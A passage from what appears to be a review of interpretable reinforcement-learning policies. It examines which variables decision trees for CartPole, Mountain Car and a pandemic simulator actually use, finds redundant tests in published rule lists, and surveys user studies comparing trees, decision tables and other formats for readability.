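For an arm with ten links and 20 variables, the simplest policy found applied a constant torque in one direction and used none of the variables. It succeeded in 96% of episodes, compared with 86% for the network. This shows that the arm can succeed most of the time without reacting to its state, and that the number of variables is a poor guide to how difficult the task is.

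### The CartPole tree in longer episodes

The two-split CartPole tree doesn't use the cart's position or speed, yet it scored 500 in all 100 test episodes. Custode and Iacca claimed that a tree keeps the variables with a big impact on the policy. If so, the position and speed must be among the "irrelevant details". But an episode of CartPole normally ends after 500 steps, so a score of 500 only shows that the pole stayed up that long.

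Custode and Iacca also tested their trees with a limit of 10,000 steps. These are the average scores of the axis-aligned trees from their ten runs:

| Run | Splits | Limit of 500 steps | Limit of 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 498.2 | 878 |
| 2 | 5 | 499.1 | 768 |
| 3 | 2 | 500.0 | 3,272 |
| 4 | 3 | 500.0 | 5,846 |
| 5 | 3 | 497.5 | 1,237 |
| 6 | 3 | 500.0 | 2,590 |
| 7 | 2 | 483.1 | 4,562 |
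| 8 | 3 | 500.0 | 5,739 |
| 9 | 2 | 499.4 | 1,179 |
| 10 | 2 | 496.1 | 689 |

The published tree must be from run 3, the only run with two splits and a perfect score in the short test. It averaged 3,272 steps, with a standard deviation of 2,719.

Scores in the short test, which had a limit of 500 steps, poorly predicted scores in the long test, which had a limit of 10,000. Run 7 had the lowest score in the short test but the third highest in the long one. The four trees with perfect scores in the short test had average scores ranging from 2,590 to 5,846 in the long one.

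Eight of the ten oblique trees scored a perfect 10,000, and the other two averaged 9,901 and 9,201. The first of these two averaged 495.68 in the short test and 9,900.68 in the long one, exactly the averages we would get if 99 episodes ran to the limit and one ended after 68 steps. The other tree's scores fit 92 full episodes and eight that lasted about 12 steps each. So the oblique trees seem to fail almost immediately or not at all, while the axis-aligned trees often fail after hundreds or thousands of steps.

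The missing variables are a likely explanation. An episode ends if the cart gets too far from the centre, even if the pole is upright. A policy that ignores the cart's position acts the same near the end of the track as in the middle, so it can't steer the cart back. If the cart drifts slowly, 500 steps may be too few for it to reach the end. Custode and Iacca also measured how far the system was from perfect balance, where all four variables are zero. The system stayed close to balance under the best oblique tree but could move far from it under the best axis-aligned one.

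This explanation is still an inference, because the oblique trees differ in other ways too. They combine the angle and angular speed in a single test, and the search could choose their constants in steps of 0.001, compared with 0.01 for the angle thresholds in axis-aligned trees. The paper prints only one of the ten axis-aligned trees, so it doesn't show which variables the others use. Setting the weights on position and speed in an oblique tree to zero and repeating the long test could settle the question, but Custode and Iacca don't report doing this.

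If the explanation is right, a variable's importance depends on how long the test lasts. A tree can safely ignore the cart's position over 500 steps, but may need it to keep the cart on the track over 10,000. The position also has the smallest weight in the published oblique tree. Ignoring small terms is a risky way to simplify a rule, because a small term can matter a lot if it corrects a slow drift.

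### Variables that stand in for each other

The pole's angle and angular speed were also enough for CartPole with several other methods. The rule from Shahnazari and colleagues and an earlier tree by Silva and colleagues both use only these two variables. This is good evidence that the result isn't specific to one training method. But none of these searches used episodes longer than 500 steps, which could be why they all dropped the cart's position.

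Dhebar and colleagues found a rule that uses the cart's position as well as the angle and angular speed, and leaves out only the cart's speed. It scored perfectly in episodes of 200 steps. So a reader who saw only this rule would have a different list of important variables.

Their explanation of it is also partly wrong. They write that the cart always moves left, whatever its position, when the pole's angle and angular speed are at the left-hand end of their ranges. With their published numbers, the cart moves left only if it is less than about 0.36 to the right of the centre. Beyond that, the same rule moves it right.

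Trees are especially likely to differ in which variable they use when two carry the same information, like the cell number and a corridor light that is on only in cells 1 to 6. The pandemic simulator has two such variables. One should be the number of people who avoided infection on the current day, and the other the number who have avoided it since the start, but Custode notes in a footnote that the simulator always returns the same number for both.

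The restrictions depend on total infections, but the best tree's first split uses the daily variable. A reader who trusted that label would think the restrictions depend on today's infections. The search could just as well have chosen the other variable, and the policy would have been identical.

The tree's two splits may need only one variable. If the counts were exact, "more than 90% never infected" would mean the same as "fewer than 10% infected so far". The policy could then depend only on the number of infections so far. It would set no restrictions at zero infections, stage 3 when fewer than 10% of people have been infected, and stage 2 at 10% or more. Counting the variables in a tree can therefore overstate how much information the policy uses and miss other variables that would have worked equally well.

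### Tests that change nothing

Trees can also contain tests that have no effect. Silva and colleagues' first CartPole tree, which Custode and Iacca reprint, has five splits. The first asks whether ω is above 0.44. If it is, the next asks whether ω is above −0.3, which must be true. A third test on the same path fails only if the pole has almost fallen over. In practice, the whole tree reduces to two splits:

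move right if ω > 0.44 or θ > 0.01, and left otherwise

This has the same form and variables as Custode and Iacca's tree but different thresholds. It scored 389, compared with 500 for theirs, so using the right variables is not enough to balance the pole.

Some unnecessary tests are harder to spot because they matter elsewhere in the tree. In the Mountain Car tree, one path to "accelerate right" requires a speed of at least 0, a position of −0.3 or less and a speed of at least 0.035. Only the last test is needed, because the car accelerates right at any position if its speed is at least 0.035. A reader who sees all three tests could wrongly conclude that the decision depends on the position. Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva found that paths in decision trees in general often contain more tests than their conclusions need.

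The rule lists from Shahnazari and colleagues contain many such tests, even though their search penalised every extra one. Their list for Mountain Car has five rules and seven tests. The first rule accelerates the car right if its velocity is above zero, and the remaining rules accelerate it left in any other state it can realistically reach. The list is therefore equivalent to a tree with one split.

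Their policy for Acrobot, in which an agent swings up a two-part pendulum, also has seven tests, in three rules:

- The first rule requires the sine of an angle to be below −4, which is impossible.
- The second includes the same test twice.
- The third chooses the same action as the default, so it makes no difference.

This leaves one rule with two tests. Yet Shahnazari and colleagues write that each rule corresponds to a "distinct behavioral motif", such as stabilising the pendulum near its target. People can evidently find meaning in rules that do nothing. A program could have caught all these cases by checking whether each rule ever changes the agent's action.

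### Actions in states the agent never reached

A tree has an output for every state, even one the agent never met in training. A leaf usually covers a region of states, and a reader can't tell which part of it the agent visited. Visit counts can reveal such gaps in a Q-table, but most published trees don't show them.

In the pandemic tree, the leaf for stage 2 applies whenever at least 10% of the town has been infected. During the tests, the town normally reached that level after a period of stage 3 restrictions. The tree would also choose stage 2 for a town where half the population had caught the virus before anyone reacted, but the reported results don't show that this would be a good decision.

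Removing unused branches can hide the problem. When Dhebar and colleagues simplified their robot-arm tree, they gave the two remaining leaves new actions based on the states the arm visited. If the arm started in an unusual position, it might need one of the deleted branches, but the smaller tree doesn't show that those branches existed.

### How to check a reading

A researcher can find out what a finished tree depends on by changing one variable while leaving the tree alone. Suppose a tree for the corridor where the light is on only in cells 1 to 6 tests only the light. If someone switches the light on and off at random, the robot will start going the wrong way. This shows that the policy depends on the light, but not that the task does.

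To find out what the task requires, the researcher must remove the variable and train a new tree. Without the light, the new tree would use the cell number and do just as well, so the light isn't necessary. The cell number isn't necessary either, because a tree trained without it could use the light. A researcher who removed one variable at a time would conclude that neither mattered. Researchers therefore need to test removing variables that carry similar information both separately and together.

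Repeating the training helps show which choices are arbitrary. If ten runs produce ten good trees and all of them test the pole's angle, the angle is probably important. If half of them use one infection count and half use the other, the choice between them is largely arbitrary. Even with many runs, though, all of the trees may leave out the same important variable. In CartPole, keeping the cart's position would bring little benefit during the search unless the training episodes were longer.

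The thresholds should be tested separately. Custode and Iacca tested how precise the variables had to be by adding random noise to them. The CartPole tree still worked with noise of about 0.02 (standard deviation), but the best axis-aligned tree for Mountain Car failed with noise below 0.005, the spacing between its possible speed thresholds. The Mountain Car tree's rules are easy to state, but following them requires accurate measurements. They should be useful for understanding the simulated task, but much less useful for controlling a real car with an imperfect speedometer.

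The most thorough check would train trees on every possible set of variables. CartPole has only 15 sets, so this is feasible even with several runs per set. The pandemic simulator has 12 variables and 4,095 sets, so a researcher would have to start with the variables most likely to carry overlapping information, such as the counts of people who have and haven't been infected.

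## Whether people understand trees better than tables

Removing a variable or adding noise can show whether someone has read a tree correctly, but not how easily they read it. Custode and Iacca interpreted their trees themselves, so the claim that trees are easier to interpret than tables still needs evidence from other readers. In the best-known experiment, readers did best with tables, which seems to contradict the claim, but those tables were very different from Q-tables and already grouped similar cases together.

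### An experiment that tables won

Huysmans and colleagues (2011), in *An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule*, compared four ways of presenting a model that sorts cases into classes: decision tables, binary decision trees, ordinary if-then rules and oblique rules, which test weighted sums. Inexperienced users solved problems with the models, and the researchers measured their accuracy, response time and confidence. Decision tables did significantly better on all three. In a vote afterwards, users also clearly preferred them for ease of use.

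A decision table lists conditions at the top and actions at the bottom, and each column is a rule. Mues, Huysmans and colleagues (2004), in *Comprehensible Credit-Scoring Knowledge Visualization Using Decision Tables and Diagrams*, used the format to present rules that a program had extracted from a neural network. Custode and Iacca's best axis-aligned tree for Mountain Car would look like this:

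| Speed | Below 0 | Below 0 | 0 to 0.035 | 0 to 0.035 | 0 to 0.035 | 0.035 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Position** | −0.9 or less | Above −0.9 | Below −0.4 | −0.4 to −0.3 | Above −0.3 | Any |
| **Accelerate** | Right | Left | Right | Left | Right | Right |

A Q-table for the same task, with 20 bins per variable, has 1,200 numbers, while the decision table has six columns and no Q-values. One way to make a decision table is to start with a column for every combination of conditions and then merge neighbouring columns that have the same action. In the corridor, this would reduce 18 columns (nine cells, each with the light on or off) to two.

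The experiment suggests that once someone has grouped the states, a tree may not be the best way to present the groups. It doesn't show that people find Q-tables easier to read than trees, and it can't show that grouping helps, because all four formats group cases.

One possible reason is that a decision table keeps each variable in one place. The Mountain Car tree tests position at four nodes, so a reader who wants to know how position affects the action has to collect those tests from different branches. In the table, they are all in one row.

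*An Exploration And Validation of Visual Factors in Understanding Classification Rule Sets* (2021) examined this effect directly in an experiment with 338 people in four groups. One group read rules in which a variable could appear anywhere. The other three read rules that kept each variable in its own column, with different mixtures of symbols and graphics. People were fastest when the rules were aligned and used graphics, and they were no less accurate.

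This could explain why decision tables did well, but other comparisons have had mixed results. Subramanian, Nosek and colleagues studied the question in *A Comparison of the Decision Table and Tree* (1992), when systems analysts used both formats to explain program logic to programmers. *Visualizing Rule Sets* (2021) discusses earlier comparisons of tables, trees and text, whose results conflict on which format is best. The success of decision tables in one experiment may depend on the tasks and how the researchers drew the trees.

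### People working through a policy by hand

People in classification experiments answer questions about single decisions, but a policy makes a series of decisions that affect one another. Silva, Killian and colleagues (2019) tested people on policies for CartPole in *Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees in Reinforcement Learning*, the paper that introduced the soft trees described earlier.

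Each of the 15 participants received three policies: a hard decision tree, a decision list (a tree with one long branch) and a simplified neural network. For each policy, participants worked out what the agent would do in five states. They then rated statements such as "The model's logic is easy to follow" on a scale from 1 to 7.

Participants rated the tree and the list significantly higher than the network and finished significantly faster with them (p < 0.0001 for each comparison). The paper does not report how many of the predictions were correct, so the ratings and times are weak evidence of understanding.

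The researchers had simplified the network by making its weights binary and removing its activation functions, which make a network nonlinear. Participants who saw the full network afterwards consistently said they would have given up on it, so the advantage over a real network is probably larger than it was in the experiment.

The result is also relevant to oblique trees, because the simplified network has no activation functions. It calculates only weighted sums, so its choice between two actions is equivalent to a single oblique split. Such a split gets a better complexity score M than even a two-split axis-aligned tree, but the participants preferred the tree to the network. The comparison isn't exact, because they had to work through the network rather than read one short inequality. Still, their preference is consistent with the difficulty Custode and Iacca had in explaining their own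 oblique CartPole tree.

*Specifying and Interpreting Reinforcement Learning Policies through Simulatable Machine Learning* (Tambwekar, Silva and colleagues, 2021) describes a larger study in which 231 people saw a driving agent's policy explained as a tree, a program or ordinary text. People found text easier to use but predicted the agent's actions better with a tree.

So people can prefer one explanation but understand another better. This weakens Roth and colleagues' case for small trees, because that case relied partly on people's preferences.

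The wording of the tests probably matters too. To collect examples of policies, Tambwekar and colleagues gave online workers an empty tree with 15 boxes and a list of conditions to put in them. In one task, a taxi driver has to choose between a city with traffic and a village with a wait for passengers. Most people are more familiar with traffic and waiting times than with a condition like "angular speed below 0.074", so they may find the CartPole tree much harder to use than a driving tree of the same size.

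A 2026 study of financial models also found a gap between understanding and preference. *How Simple Can It Get?* (2026) presented models for judging loans and detecting fraud in four forms. One was a mathematical formula, and the others were simplified rules. Between 92% and 100% of answers about the effect of a given condition were correct in every form, so the questions may have been too easy to reveal a difference in understanding. Preferences differed sharply by profession:

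| Preferred form | Finance and risk professionals | AI researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Directional rule | 57% | 18% |
| Points-based rules | 29% | 72% |
| Formula | 14% | 10% |

If the same is true of policies as of these models, the choice between a tree and a table may hardly matter for very short policies, and a researcher's own preference is a poor guide to what other professionals want.

### Seeing the tree while working with the agent

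A person who works alongside an agent needs to anticipate what it will do, and seeing its policy as a decision tree could help. Paleja, Ghuy and colleagues (2021) tested this in *The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming*. People worked with an agent in Minecraft, and some of them could see the tree.

Explanations made people more aware of what the agent was doing, but they didn't always improve the team's performance. Novices benefited from the greater awareness, although the extra information took mental effort to process. Experts did worse with explanations, and Paleja and colleagues concluded that paying attention to the explanation hurt them more than it helped.

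The experts may have understood the tree despite this result, but reading it during a task takes time they could have spent on the task itself. An expert who studied the tree beforehand might benefit from it, as might an engineer who checks a policy before anyone uses it. Both cases are closer to the one Custode and Iacca had in mind, in which a researcher examines a finished agent.

### Teaching people a learned strategy

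If people can learn from a tree, they should make better decisions after reading it. Skirzyński, Becker and Lieder (2021) tested this in *Automatic discovery of interpretable planning strategies*, which Saulières lists among seventeen works that train a tree to imitate another agent.

Researchers used reinforcement learning to find good planning strategies, such as how to choose which information to look up before making a decision. A program called AI-Interpret then turned the strategies into simple rules, and the researchers gave these rules to people as flowcharts of yes-or-no questions, which are decision trees.

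The flowcharts significantly improved people's planning and decisions in three large experiments, each on a different type of decision problem. In a fourth experiment, they helped more than training with feedback on performance.

AI-Interpret searches for a simple rule that describes a large subset of the original strategy's behaviour, and it checks that the rule performs well. The rule omits some of the strategy, much as a tree can discard "irrelevant details", but people still gained something useful from it. This result is the best evidence that a simplified policy can pass on knowledge from a reinforcement learner to a person.

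The researchers compared flowcharts with other kinds of help or with no help, but not with Q-tables. Their experiments therefore show that people can learn from a tree, but not that they learn more from it than they would from a table.

People can also follow a flowchart without understanding why it works. Suppose someone learns to steer the corridor robot with the rule "go right if the cell number is below 7, and left otherwise". They will steer it perfectly until the charger moves to cell 4, but then they will keep sending the robot to cell 7 unless they realise that the threshold marks the charger's position. This is easier to work out from the full table, because its values rise towards the charger from both sides. A good test of understanding would take the flowchart away and change the task slightly.

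### Measuring readability without readers

Experiments with people are slow and expensive, so researchers usually estimate readability from the policy itself. Ringer and Tokic count a tree's leaves. Unlike the length of a program, this number doesn't change when the same tree is coded differently. But they acknowledge that a larger tree may be easier to read if its variables make more sense, and that only user studies can show which measures match human understanding.

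There is some evidence that larger models are harder to understand. Huysmans and colleagues found that people were less accurate, slower and less confident with them, according to *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* (2018). In *What makes classification trees comprehensible?* (2016), Piltaver and colleagues surveyed 69 people with 98 questions and also found a clear link between a tree's complexity and how well people understood it.

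The most important factor in their survey, however, was how deep into the tree a person had to go to answer the question. Two trees with the same number of leaves can differ a lot in depth. In a balanced tree with eight leaves, every decision takes three tests. In a decision list with eight leaves, the average over the leaves is about 4.4 tests, and the longest path has seven.

But an agent doesn't visit all leaves equally often. Suppose half of the states it meets leave the list at the first test, half of the rest at the second, and so on. Following the agent then takes about two tests per decision, fewer than in the balanced tree. A person who wants to check every rule still has to read all seven tests. Neither leaf counts nor M can capture this difference.

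Model size also has a different effect on which models people prefer. *On Cognitive Preferences* cites a study by Allahyari and Lavesson in which people considered larger models more comprehensible on one dataset and smaller ones more comprehensible on another. It also mentions that medical experts rejected a decision tree's rules as too short. A doctor may expect a diagnosis to depend on several symptoms and distrust a rule that uses only one. People might distrust the pandemic tree from Custode's thesis for a similar reason, since it sets restrictions without checking whether the hospital is full.

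In their 2025 experiments, Kohler and colleagues used two measures that apply to many kinds of policy. They used the time a computer takes to choose an action as a proxy for the effort of following one decision, and the size of the program in bytes as a proxy for the effort of reading the whole policy. These measures correspond to the two meanings of simulatability that Lipton described.

To make the comparison fair, the researchers first "unfolded" each policy into plain Python code with every calculation written out. Otherwise, a large network could look simple because one short command performs thousands of multiplications. Before unfolding, policies of the same type got almost the same score whatever their size, but afterwards larger ones scored worse.

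As an example of unfolding, Kohler and colleagues print a linear policy for Mountain Car. With position x and speed v, it calculates three scores:

left = 0.969x − 30.830v + 0.575

coast = −0.205x + 22.592v − 0.63

right = −0.763x + 8.237v + 0.054

The agent takes the action with the highest score. At a position of −0.5 and a speed of 0.01, the scores are about −0.22, −0.30 and 0.52, so it accelerates right. Choosing the action this way takes six multiplications, six additions or subtractions, and two comparisons. A tree that tests only whether the speed is below zero takes one comparison.

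For a person, multiplying −30.830 by 0.01 and keeping track of the sign is harder than checking whether 0.01 is below zero. A processor does either almost instantly, so computing time probably understates how much harder weighted sums are for people.

Kohler and colleagues argue that their measures lead to similar conclusions to earlier user studies, in which people found trees easier to understand than equations. Trees ran faster than networks, which is consistent with those studies. But networks sometimes did better on program size than trees with a similar number of parameters. They count this as agreement with earlier work too, because Lipton had said that a compact network could be easier to read than a deep tree.

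This makes the measures hard to prove wrong. If trees score better on one measure and networks on the other, almost any result from human readers would agree with one of the measures. The researchers also found that a verification program took less time to check networks that were simpler by their measures, but this again tests computers rather than people. They didn't test the measures on new readers.

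The experiments didn't include Q-tables, but the two measures would probably disagree about them even more than about trees. A computer can find an entry in a table almost equally fast whether the table has 400 states or ten million, so a Q-table would look very easy by time but very hard by size. The result would also depend on how someone unfolded the table. If the program checked the states one by one, a table with 400 states would need about 200 checks for an average decision, although a person doesn't read a sorted table that way.

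### Which form suits which question

None of these experiments gave the same readers a Q-table and a tree of the same policy, so the evidence for choosing between them is indirect. The best choice probably depends on what the reader wants to know.

Few formats are better than a table for finding the best action in a single state, if a computer can search it. The table also shows how much worse the other actions are. A small tree may be quicker to use on paper, because the reader doesn't have to work out which bin a position of −0.47 belongs to. This advantage disappears as the path gets longer, which fits the finding by Piltaver and colleagues about depth. Silva and colleagues tested this kind of task, but they compared trees only with a decision list and a network.

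Unless the table is tiny, people need a summary to understand a whole policy. Six columns are clearly easier to understand than 1,200 numbers, but choosing between summaries is harder. With two variables, a coloured map could work very well, because it is graphical and keeps each variable on its own axis, the combination that people read fastest in the rule experiment.

With more variables, a decision table works well if most rules test the same ones, while a tree is better if different branches test different ones. Suppose a balanced tree has eight leaves, and each of its seven splits tests a different variable. The equivalent decision table would have seven rows, one for each variable, and eight columns, one for each leaf. Each column would contain only three conditions, so 32 of the 56 cells would be marked "any". The Taxi task has a similar pattern on a smaller scale, since the destination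 matters only once the passenger is on board.

A decision diagram can be even shorter than a tree. Mues and colleagues describe it as a generalisation of a tree in which branches can rejoin. The corridor tree, for example, splits on the light first and then repeats the threshold at 7 on both sides. In a diagram of the same policy, both answers about the light could lead to the same test, which would make it obvious that the light doesn't matter.

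Readers should be able to see which variables a policy uses much more easily in a decision table or a small tree than in a Q-table. A decision table has one row per variable, so a missing variable is easy to notice. A Q-table doesn't show this directly, so the reader has to compare its rows.

These experiments mostly tested whether people could follow a model, predict an agent's actions or make better decisions with a flowchart, not whether they learned which variables matter in the task itself. Someone could predict every action of the two-split CartPole tree and still conclude, probably wrongly, that the cart's position never matters.
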